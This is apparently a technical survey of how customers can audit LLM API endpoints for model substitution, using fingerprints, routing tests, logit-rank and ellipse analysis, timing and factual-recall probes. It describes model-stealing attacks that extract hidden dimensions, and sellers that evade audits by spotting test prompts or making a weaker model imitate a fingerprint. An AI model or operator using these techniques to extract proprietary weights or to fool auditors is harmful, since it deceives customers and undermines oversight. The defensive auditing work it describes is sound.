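An operator who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare its current answers with its past ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this with very few tokens by using "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

If the scores of the two tokens differ by d, the higher one wins with probability

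p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. In an exact tie, p is 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights then raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 0.5025, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 0.99995, so an answer that used to vary is now always the same. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is far ahead, low temperature has the opposite effect and hides the change completely.

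To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties between answers should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and variation between server runs create many of them. Of the 131 endpoints they searched, 78% had at least one border input. They collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check uses only three new answers per prompt.

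Each method was tested on models with known alterations and scored by how often it gave an altered model a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one. The paper's method scored 90% and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the MMD test at temperature zero scored 88% and cost $67 a year. On models that had received a single step of retraining, the paper's method scored 87%.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days. Three answers per prompt are very few, since a model choosing between two equally likely answers would give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. They therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this standard. One change matched the public log of Together AI,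 which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one.

The other seven show why such findings need careful interpretation, since new hardware or a software update would break a tie just as a new model would. The method also depends on low temperatures, so it would lose most of its advantage on Claude Fable 5.1, which allows only a temperature of 1.

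### Identifying a model from one-word answers

The tests described so far can show that an endpoint differs from a reference, but most of them can't suggest which model is running instead. To suggest one, a tester needs samples from many models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected samples from 165 models with trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, or a colour, an animal or a city. Language models favour some answers even when asked to choose at random, and each model has different biases. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly picked 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly picked 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

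There were ten kinds of request in four languages, which makes 40 sets of answers per model. To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the 40 sets:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For models A and B above, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

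Misses and false alarms each occurred 7.3% of the time at the threshold that makes them equally common. The rate was 10.6% with only eight of the 40 sets, or about 120 requests. But these figures come from comparing two halves of one collection, mostly from the same servers. Two samples of one model were closer than samples of two different models in 97% of comparisons within a collection, but in 88% when the two samples of one model came from different providers.

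Error rates like these matter a lot when cheating is rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 endpoints where 50 run the wrong model, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 46 of those 50, along with about 69 of the 950 that run the right model. Most of the flagged endpoints would therefore be running the right model.

Bruckner found that 10 of 34 pairs of providers advertising the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models, and lists updated weights and permitted quantization among the innocent explanations. The method's best result concerns Palmyra X5, which Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, markets as its own model. Its distance from an open Qwen model was 0.141, close to the median distance of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. That is strong evidence of a close relationship, though the test can't distinguish the Qwen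 model itself from a lightly retrained copy. The test also excludes every model that must reason before it answers, because reasoning changes how the model picks its word.

### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller that wants to save money without attracting attention might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If P is the distribution of answers from the genuine model, R is that of the cheaper one and ε is the fraction, the customer receives answers from

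Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) works out how many requests a test needs in this situation. Its system, IRIS, prompts models for random digits or short random strings and trains a classifier to identify each model from patterns in its answers.

When the substitute answers everything (ε = 1), the error falls exponentially with the number of requests m:

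error ≈ c × e^(−Im)

The error is the chance that a batch of genuine answers looks more suspicious than a batch of the same size from the substitute. The rate I is higher for models that differ more, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and I = 0.5, six requests give an error of 5% and twelve give 0.25%. IRIS estimates I from batches of up to four answers from known models, so the tester can decide how many requests to use before sending any to the suspect endpoint.

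Partial routing is harder, because most answers are genuine and contain no evidence of the substitute. The cost depends on whether the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives, which Zhang and colleagues call tells. If a fraction q of the substitute's answers are tells, then catching at least one with 95% probability takes about

m = ln(20) / (εq)

requests. With q = 0.5, this is 60 requests when the substitute handles 10% of traffic and 120 when it handles 5%. Without clear tells, the tester can only look for a small shift in the average. Halving the substitute's share halves that shift, and detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers.

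Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter. It identified the right model 68% of the time from one answer and 98% of the time from 32. They also built artificial mixtures from real responses. In one analysis, the typical number of requests needed to tell mixed traffic from honest traffic was 8 when the substitute handled 40% of traffic, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%, as the formula with tells predicts.

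A stricter version of IRIS with a fixed false-alarm rate used 80 requests. When 30% of traffic went to a substitute model, it detected 85% of cases, raised false alarms 1.7% of the time and estimated the substitute's share to within about 4 percentage points. These results cover 218 of the 272 possible model pairings. The other 54 included closely related models and models whose answers had few distinctive patterns. In tests by Fang and colleagues, who have a competing method, IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints, so its false-alarm rate may depend a good deal on how the tester sets it up.

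The formulas above all assume that the reseller chooses a model afresh for each answer. Fang and colleagues examine a case where it chooses once per batch, because their test sends up to ten questions in a single request. Ten wrong answers may then come from one routing decision, and a tester who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

They therefore give each batch one vote per round. They calculate the share of answers in the new reply that disagree with the stored ones, and compare it with the same share for an earlier reply from the genuine model. The vote is +1 if the new share is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. They then run a second round, in which the reseller routes every batch again, and add up the votes from both rounds.

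Fang and colleagues measured the test's power by replaying stored responses from eight pairs of models. For the test to catch 95% of cases with two rounds, a substitute of the same class as the genuine model had to handle 22% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair. For budget substitutes, the range was 15% to 34%. When the cheaper GLM-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the second round lowered the share needed for 95% detection from 75% to 55%. A reseller that diverted one request in ten would probably go undetected in all eight pairings.

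If the tester knows which model is the substitute, they can estimate its share of the traffic from disagreement rates. Suppose the genuine model disagrees with the stored answers 4% of the time, the substitute 44% and the endpoint 14%. The endpoint's rate is (14 − 4)/(44 − 4), or a quarter, of the way from the genuine model's rate to the substitute's, so the substitute probably handles about 25% of requests.

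### Two answers from one session

A seller could also choose a model once per session and keep it. Return to model A, which answers "7" with probability 0.9, and model B, which does so with probability 0.1, and let the seller assign each session to one of them at random. Over many sessions, the share of first answers that are "7" is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A single model that answers "7" half the time looks exactly the same, so no test on single answers could tell the two services apart. Two answers from each session can. If they are independent once the model is fixed, both are "7" with probability

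0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

For the single model, the figure is 0.5² = 0.25.

| Two answers from one session | One model at 0.5 | A or B, chosen once per session |
|---|---|---|
| Both "7" | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One "7" | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Neither "7" | 0.25 | 0.41 |

In 100 sessions, the operator would expect 25 double sevens from the single model and 41 from the pair, and the single model's count would usually vary by only about four. The method needs no reference sample. But if the seller chose between A and B again for every answer, the probability of a double seven would return to 0.25 and the test could not detect the mixture.

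A single model can also produce a result of 0.41, so this result does not show that two models are at work. Suppose the seller runs one model and adds one of two hidden prompts, chosen at random with equal probability, at the start of each session. The model answers "7" with probability 0.9 under the first prompt and 0.1 under the second. The probability of a double seven is again 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. The two services also agree for any number of answers, because the calculation is the same at every step. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 however many sessions the operator runs, and only evidence from outside the answers, such as token counts, could distinguish the two services.

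Even a single network with a single prompt can produce 0.41 if the two answers are not independent. When the first answer is in the conversation, the model may repeat it for consistency. If it starts with "7" half the time and then repeats the "7" 82% of the time, the probability that both answers are "7" is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Requesting several alternative answers to one prompt avoids this, because each answer is generated without the others in its context.

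Two answers are also too few to work out what the hidden versions are like. Suppose 40% of sessions went to a version that answers "7" with probability 0.99 and 60% to one that does so with probability 0.17. To two decimal places, the probability of a single seven would still be 0.5 and the probability of two sevens would still be 0.41. A third answer distinguishes this uneven split from the even one, because the probability of three sevens is about 0.39 for the uneven split and 0.365 for the even one.

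Latent-class theorems make this general. (A latent class is a hidden group, here a group of sessions.) In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem about three-way tables of numbers, and in 2009 Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes used it to show when answers determine the hidden classes behind them. With three questions and r classes, it is enough that

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

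where each k is either r or the number of possible answers to that question, whichever is smaller. For two classes and yes-or-no questions, this is 2 + 2 + 2 ≥ 6, so three questions are just enough. Three questions with ten possible answers each could handle up to 14 classes. When the condition holds, the answer probabilities determine how large each class is and how it answers each question. The exceptions are special cases, such as two classes that answer a question identically.

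So the laboratory supplier could in principle discover that its sessions come in two kinds, and describe both, without a sample from any known model. The theorems require the supplier to fix the number of classes in advance, and the answers within a session must be independent once the class is known. If they are not, because the model remembers its earlier answers or writes all three in one reply, the analysis can find classes that do not exist. The theorems also do not specify what a class is, so it could be a network, a hidden prompt, an adapter or a reasoning-effort setting, as long as it stays the same throughout the session.

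### Sellers that treat tests differently

A dishonest seller may recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. Tests are easiest to recognise when they use a fixed list of published prompts or ask the same odd question hundreds of times. The usual defence is to make test prompts look like ordinary traffic and replace them often. Fang and colleagues had a small model reword their questions as natural requests, and still caught all ten substitutions they tried, with no false alarms in five checks. Bruckner's requests are also easy to reword, though the paper leaves open how much rewording changes the answers.

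These defences make cheating harder but don't rule it out. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tested their method against a seller who knows exactly how it works. Zhang and colleagues cite a study showing that a dishonest seller can train a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. Fang and colleagues say their test offers no cryptographic security against a seller who recognises every question.

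An honest service can also defeat these tests by sending questions to different models by topic. If the supplier's help desk sends only toxicology questions to a second model, requests for random numbers will all go to the first, and the endpoint will pass every time. To detect the second model, the supplier has to test with toxicology questions and use a reference sample of answers to the same questions.

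### What each test needs and what it can answer

| Test | Reference it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from the genuine model, or from the same endpoint earlier | The answers differ from the reference |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The genuine weights, run locally | The answers differ from those of the advertised model |
| Tail count (*API-TAIL*) | The genuine weights, run under many honest settings | More answers are unusual than honest settings would explain |
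| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | The endpoint's own earlier answers | Something has changed since then |
| One-word fingerprints (Bruckner) | Answers from a trusted source of the advertised model, and from other models to name a match | The advertised model is probably not answering, and which known model is closest |
| Knowledge test (Fang and colleagues) | The developer's official API | The advertised model is probably not giving all the answers |
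| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers from the advertised model and from likely substitutes | Which known model is answering, and roughly how often |
| Agreement within sessions | None | Something hidden differs between sessions, or the answers within a session are not independent |

The first four tests check whether behaviour has changed or differs from a reference, and the next three check which model answered. None of them can establish how the service is built. Agreement within sessions comes closest, because it can reveal that the seller is making a hidden choice, though not what the options are.

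The knowledge test would probably suit the supplier best, because it suspects that it is getting Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5, and the random-number methods are weakest at distinguishing such closely related models. Fang and colleagues detected all 12 substitutions within a model family, and their questions already cover drug half-lives. The supplier could request each model by name, ask both the same half-life questions with its help desk's instructions included, and keep the questions on which they reliably differ. If the help desk's toxicology answers then match Opus 5 while its invoice answers match Opus 5.5, the supplier has good evidence that two models are answering.

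## Estimating a network's size from token probabilities, timing and factual recall

The supplier can compare its help desk with Opus 5 only because Anthropic sells Opus 5 under its own name. If the second model had no public endpoint, the supplier would have no reference sample and would have to infer the network's properties from the service's behaviour. Size is the easiest to infer. It affects the probabilities a network produces, how long it takes to respond and how many obscure facts it can reproduce. If the invoice answers and the toxicology answers pointed to networks of different sizes, the supplier would have good evidence that its service uses two networks.

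### The trace in the output scores

The last step of a language model turns a list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here z is the list of scores (the logits), and W is the output layer, a grid of weights with one row for each token. The length of h is the hidden dimension, d, which is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more. Every list of scores is a mixture of the d columns of W, in amounts set by h.

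Take a toy network with four tokens and d = 2, whose output layer has the columns (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A prompt that leads to h = (2, 3) gets the scores

2 × (1, 0, 2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 7, −1)

No prompt can produce the scores (1, 1, 1, 1), because no combination of the two columns equals that list. Given two independent lists of scores, an outsider could write every later list as a combination of them. In general, the number of independent lists in a collection (its rank) can't exceed d, however many prompts are used. An outsider can therefore find d by collecting lists until new ones stop raising the rank.

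It makes little difference that APIs return log-probabilities instead of scores. Each log-probability is the token's score minus a number that is the same for every token in that list, so subtracting the list's average removes that number. The outsider doesn't need the whole vocabulary, since any selection of more than d tokens will normally give the same rank. Rounding errors cause more trouble because they make every list look slightly independent of the others. Researchers deal with this by calculating the strength of each independent direction (its singular value) and looking for the point where the strengths drop sharply.

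### Two attacks in 2024 and the response to them

Two teams used this argument on commercial models at about the same time. OpenAI's API then gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the bias to bring unlikely tokens into view. They added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, so that these joined the usual favourite, R, in the top five. If y is a reported log-probability, the true gap between token i and the favourite is

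z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

Reading 100,000 tokens four at a time takes 25,000 requests for each prompt. Measuring d takes fewer, because a selection of tokens is enough.

On five of six open models, the method estimated the hidden dimension to within one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions. OpenAI then let the team try the method on five of its own models. They measured 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders rarely get this kind of confirmation of their conclusions about closed models.

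In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The strengths of the dimensions in these lists dropped sharply somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's hidden dimension was 4,096, since developers tend to choose powers of two and every faulty list can add a spurious dimension. With 504 faulty lists, for example, 4,096 would look like 4,600. They then guessed that about 7 billion weights were active for each token, because most known models with that hidden dimension are about that size. This second guess is much weaker, because only convention connects the hidden dimension to the number of layers. A mixture of experts could also hold many more weights in total, as they acknowledge.

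After Carlini and colleagues warned the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A seller could also mislead an attacker. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns with small weights to GPT-2 Small's output layer and fed them random numbers. This made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

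### NightVision

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, looked for what an attacker could still learn. They assumed an API that allows no bias and reports the log-probability only of the token the model actually chose. They describe this as usual among commercial providers now, although OpenAI's documentation still lists up to 20 alternatives for models that support them. Their attack, NightVision, appeared in July 2026 and has five steps:

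1. Write thousands of strange prompts that mix scripts, emoji and Braille, so that the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.
2. Send each prompt over and over at a temperature of 2, and record each chosen token with its log-probability.
3. Keep the tokens that came up for every prompt, and discard the prompts that share too few. This leaves a table without gaps, with one row per prompt and one column per token.
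4. Look for the collapse in strengths in this table, and round the result to a multiple of 128. This is the estimate of d.
5. Time the model on long prompts that need very short answers, and use d to estimate the number of layers and then the number of weights.

The common set of tokens in step 3 makes the attack expensive. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, all equally likely, and the attacker needs 4,096 tokens that come up for every one of 5,000 prompts. After N samples, the chance that a given token has still not come up for a given prompt is about e^(−N/100,000). For 4,096 tokens, or 4.1% of the vocabulary, to come up for all 5,000 prompts,

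(1 − e^(−N/100,000))^5,000 = 0.041

so N is about 736,000. That is nearly 3.7 billion requests to find one number. Discarding awkward prompts reduces the bill, but real models never spread their probability this evenly, which increases it.

Step 5 relies on the fact that a network compares the tokens of a prompt with one another before it writes anything. For long prompts, this work grows with the square of the length, so Ellis and colleagues model the time to the first token as

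T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt, and α and β are constants that they fit on models of known design. Suppose the target has the same d as a reference model with 32 layers, but its time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ². The formula then gives 48 layers. It would also give 48 if the target had 32 layers and ran on hardware that was 1.5 times slower.

For a network with the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of weights is roughly

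P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

With V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, the estimate is 8.0 billion parameters, which is correct for Llama 3 8B. The estimate can be far off for networks with other proportions.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its mean error on hidden dimension was 23% overall and 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Twelve estimates were within 10%, and four of those were exact. When NightVision was given the correct hidden dimension, its mean error on both depth and parameter count was about 53% for models above three billion parameters. Below that size, the errors often exceeded 100%. When it used its own estimates of hidden dimension on the larger models, its mean error on parameter count was about 65%.

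In the hardest cases, estimates of hidden dimension were off by 49% to 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest budget did not produce enough data to show all 4,096 dimensions, so the estimate was too low. The timing formula needed a different value of β for models in the Qwen 3.5 family, so an attacker would do better to identify the family first.

For models with billions of weights, the attack needed more than 200 billion tokens. That many tokens would cost $200,000 at $1 per million, or $1 million at $5 per million. The median budget was about twice as large. At 40 tokens per request, 200 billion tokens would also require 5 billion requests, which would take 58 days at 1,000 requests per second. The 2024 attack would have used 12 to 190 times fewer tokens if the APIs had still allowed it.

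Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves. None was a frontier model, and the largest hidden dimension was 4,096. NightVision shows that the restrictions have not completely removed the trace, but it doesn't yet give operators a practical way to measure a frontier model. It needs a service that returns at least some log-probabilities, and a fixed temperature of 1, as on Claude Fable 5.1, would make collecting the common tokens even slower.

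### Can the rank show one network or two?

Suppose a router chooses between network A, with a hidden dimension of 4,096, and network B, with 6,144, and both use the same vocabulary. Scores from A are weighted sums of A's 4,096 columns, and scores from B are weighted sums of B's 6,144. A collection of scores from both networks can therefore have a rank of up to 4,096 + 6,144 = 10,240.

One network with a hidden dimension of 10,240 can have the same rank. In fact, the merged network described earlier, which holds A's and B's weights side by side, is such a network. The pooled rank alone can't separate the two designs. The supplier would learn more by measuring the rank of invoice answers and toxicology answers separately, then pooling them. In the ideal case it would find one of these patterns:

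| Scores collected from | One network, d = 10,240 | A for invoices, B for toxicology | One network, d = 4,096 | Two unrelated networks, both d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice prompts | 10,240 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Toxicology prompts | 10,240 | 6,144 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Both together | 10,240 | 10,240 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

Two networks of the same size give the same separate ranks as one network, but a different pooled rank. If the two networks differ in size, their separate ranks differ too. To see the full pattern, the supplier would need more lists in each group than the hidden dimension, or more than 10,240 for the first column.

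A large network could also show a low rank on one topic if the invoice prompts are all much alike, because it may use only some of its dimensions on them. The supplier could reduce this risk by adding varied, unrelated text to every prompt. Even a result free of this problem would not rule out the merged network, though its running cost makes it an unlikely choice.

Once the supplier has enough lists of scores from one group, it can also test single answers. It tries to write a new list as a mixture of the old ones and measures the remainder. Finlayson and colleagues did this with several saved versions of one small Pythia model. An output from one version fitted that version's lists but left a clear remainder against lists from the versions saved just before and after it. The test would therefore detect individual requests that a router sent to another network. The 504 surplus dimensions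 in GPT-3.5 Turbo could in principle have come from 504 answers by another network, and a test of this kind would distinguish that explanation from ordinary faults.

All of these tests can miss an adapter or a steering vector. If it acts before the output layer, it changes h into another list, h′, and the output layer computes Wh′, which is still a mixture of the same d columns. The probabilities may change a great deal while the set of possible outputs stays the same. Added instructions and a lower reasoning effort also change only h, so they have the same effect.

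An adapter on the output layer itself does leave a trace, though possibly a small one. With the notation used earlier, the scores become

(W + BA)h′ = Wh′ + B(Ah′)

If B has 16 columns, the second term can add at most 16 dimensions. A pooled collection would then have a rank of up to 4,112 instead of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues propose looking for such small changes but leave the method to later work.

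The supplier could use this weakness. If its toxicology answers looked quite different from its invoice answers but the pooled rank stayed at 4,096, an independently trained second network would be very unlikely. The remaining explanations would be a hidden instruction, an effort setting, an adapter, a steering vector, or a retrained copy that kept the original output layer. The steering vectors that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 would probably have produced this pattern, visible to anyone able to measure it.

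### Ellipse signatures

The rank depends only on the length of h. Most networks also normalise their internal numbers just before the output layer, which fixes their overall size and puts a second restriction on the scores. With two numbers, all the lists of one fixed size lie on a circle. An output layer that triples the first number and leaves the second alone stretches the circle into an ellipse:

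(X/3)² + Y² = 1

The scores (1.8, 0.8) lie on the ellipse because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (1.8, 1) doesn't because 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. A real network's scores also lie on an ellipse, but in thousands of dimensions, and each network has its own ellipse.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether the ellipse identifies the network. Before the test, they adjusted outputs from four open models so that each model's outputs would pass the others' rank tests. The model that had produced an output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the finished version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it. A single token position is enough, provided the tester has the probabilities of the whole vocabulary there.

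Recovering the ellipse takes a lot of data and computation. Determining its shape requires about d(d + 3)/2 lists of scores, where d is the hidden dimension, or 8.4 million lists when d is 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough data would have cost about $1,000 for the small babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the estimate was over $16 million. The work of calculating the ellipse from this data grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-weight model.

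Finlayson and colleagues see this as an advantage. A forger who can't work out the ellipse can't easily produce scores that lie on it, whereas anyone who has measured the rank can pass the rank test. They suggest that a developer could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check whether a disputed output came from that developer's model. An operator acting alone can't run this check on a closed model. The developer also has to release log-probabilities, and when the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, for a handful of models.

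Like the rank, the signature stays the same when a steering vector acts before the normalisation, because the scores only move to a different point on the same ellipse. A match is therefore excellent evidence of which output layer produced the scores, but much weaker evidence that nobody has altered the rest of the network.

### What delays can and cannot reveal

The usual way to get from speed to size starts from the fact that a server has to read all the active weights from memory for each token it writes. If a network has 100 billion active weights at one byte each, and the hardware reads 10,000 gigabytes per second, one user's answer can't run faster than

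10,000 / 100 = 100 tokens per second

Storing each weight in half a byte or using twice as much hardware would double that limit without changing the number of weights. A mixture of experts with 10 billion active weights could reach 1,000 tokens per second whatever its total number of weights. Analysts who estimate size from speed and price therefore accept an uncertainty of at least a factor of two, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026).

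Server load also distorts estimates based on timing, so the same network may seem larger on a busy afternoon than at three in the morning. An operator can reduce this problem by alternating the two kinds of request over several days.

Alternating them doesn't help with speculative decoding, because its effect depends on the text. In this technique, a small network drafts several tokens and the large network checks them all in one pass, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. If each drafted token has a probability a of passing and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

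(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

This formula assumes the checks are independent. With four drafted tokens, it gives 4.1 tokens per pass when a is 0.9 and 1.9 when a is 0.5. Replies about invoices follow familiar patterns, so they might appear twice as fast as replies about toxicology, even though the same large network checks every token. Two networks are involved, but with the standard method the text has the same probabilities as if the large one had worked alone. An operator would be wrong to conclude from the speeds that a different model was answering about toxicology.

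Caching also changes delays, but researchers have used it to learn something about a network's design. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, tested the APIs of 17 companies. It compared response times for prompts that a server might have stored with times for prompts it could not have seen. One of the models was an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. The timings suggested that this model could reuse stored work when a new text began the same way as an earlier one.

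The audit inferred from this that the embedding model is decoder-only, like a chat model. In a decoder-only network, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the calculations for the opening stay valid whatever comes next. In the main alternative, every token can also draw on later ones, so a new ending changes the calculations for the opening. The inference assumes that the time saved came from reusing the opening's calculations. If so, it is a good inference, because the alternative design would make that reuse impossible.

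Concluding anything is much harder when the second request is no faster. It may go to a server that has not stored the text, or changes in load may hide the difference. For example, the audit's timing test did not detect DeepSeek's caching.

The supplier could adapt the idea by sending a long, new passage followed by an invoice question, then the same passage followed by a toxicology question. Stored calculations depend on the weights, so two different networks can't share them. If the second request is reliably faster than one with a fresh passage, the same weights probably processed the passage both times. That would be evidence against a router that sends toxicology questions straight to another network. It would not rule out a fallback, because the first network might process the passage before a classifier stops the request. If the second request isn't faster, the supplier learns little,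 because an extra instruction placed before the passage would make the stored calculations useless even with one network.

### How many facts does the network know?

Li instead estimated size by counting facts. Nobody can work out the founding year of a small museum from general principles, so a network that reliably gives the right year must have stored it. If 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits. According to earlier research, language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a billion such facts would need at least 2 billion weights.

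Li's test has 1,400 questions on subjects such as founding years, geography and the work of little-known computer scientists. Six reference models of increasing size sort the questions into seven levels. A question belongs to level 3, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. After removing 89 flawed questions, mostly about people or places that share a name, Li tested 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers, averaged over the levels, followed a straight line:

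A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + c

where N is the number of weights and c is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Reading the line backwards turns a score into a size.

Li tested the method by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. Some were much worse. The method estimated about 490 billion weights for Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimate.

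For mixtures of experts, factual recall scores followed total weights more closely than active weights (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Speed depends mainly on active weights, so a service that matches a trillion-weight network on factual recall but generates text as fast as a 30-billion-weight one may well be a mixture of experts. It could also be a small network with a search tool, or a router that sends hard factual questions to a larger network.

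The estimate is very sensitive to the score. One extra percentage point raises it by about 16%, and ten extra points more than quadruple it. In the revised paper, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion weights for GPT-5.5 (90% interval: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (90% interval: 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). These intervals are probably too narrow, because only two calibration points lie above one trillion.

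The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the scoring in the code didn't match the description, and that estimates for frontier models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li replied under the username bojieli with a list of alternative estimates. When each wrong answer lost a full mark and the calibration used only mixture-of-experts models, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.8 trillion weights if a level's score could not fall below zero and 2.6 trillion if it could. Both scoring rules fitted the open models about equally well. Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest", and the revised paper drops the penalty and reports ranges.

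A more basic objection is that a score measures only the facts a network gives in its answers, and it may have stored more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, 51.1%. On the fifth level, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%. The size estimates for later Claude Opus models also fell, from about 1.3 trillion weights for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower limits.

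Networks also fail to retrieve facts that they have stored. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* reports that many factual errors by frontier models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, are failures of this kind. Reasoning can help with retrieval. In Li's data, switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which by Li's formula makes the network look 12 times larger, even though its weights are the same. The average gain over 30 pairs was only 2.3 points, but an operator cannot know whether a closed model is typical.

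Li's calibration already accounts for retrieval failures, since the open models have them too. These failures distort an estimate only when the target model fails more or less often than the open models do. The scale also seems to stay accurate over time. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones did not recall significantly more facts than older ones of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month at a fixed size. Factual recall is therefore a much better guide to size than general ability, though still a rough one.

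Li also used these questions to look for shared weights, by comparing models' wrong answers. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong about a rare fact, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the figure was zero. Like the similar knowledge test by Fang and colleagues, this method needs caution. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions that both got wrong, which is above Li's threshold for shared weights, but Li considers the sample too small to support a conclusion.

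The supplier cares less about the network's absolute size than about whether the model knows less in one kind of conversation than in another. The supplier could take 1,000 obscure questions unrelated to chemistry and ask each one in two new conversations, once after an invoice question and once after a toxicology question. If about 70% of the answers are right, chance will usually produce a difference of no more than about 2 points between the two scores. A drop of 10 points after toxicology would need another explanation, and by Li's formula it would fit a network about a quarter of the size.

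An instruction to be careful could cause the same drop by increasing refusals, so the supplier should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Lower reasoning effort could also reduce the score. If the second network is about as large as the first and was trained on similar text, the two scores may not differ.

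## Labels, token counts, self-descriptions and signed records

The supplier could skip most of this measuring if it trusted the records that come with each answer, which include a model name and a token count. The seller also publishes limits for each product, and anyone can ask the model what it is. Some of these records are much easier to get wrong or fake than others. The table lists them from least to most reliable.

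| Record | Who or what produces it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | The network, from its training and its prompt | Training text or a hidden prompt can supply the wrong name |
| Model name in the response | The seller's software | A reseller can put any name there |
| Token counts and bills | The seller's software | A reseller can change the numbers, but they have to stay plausible for every text |
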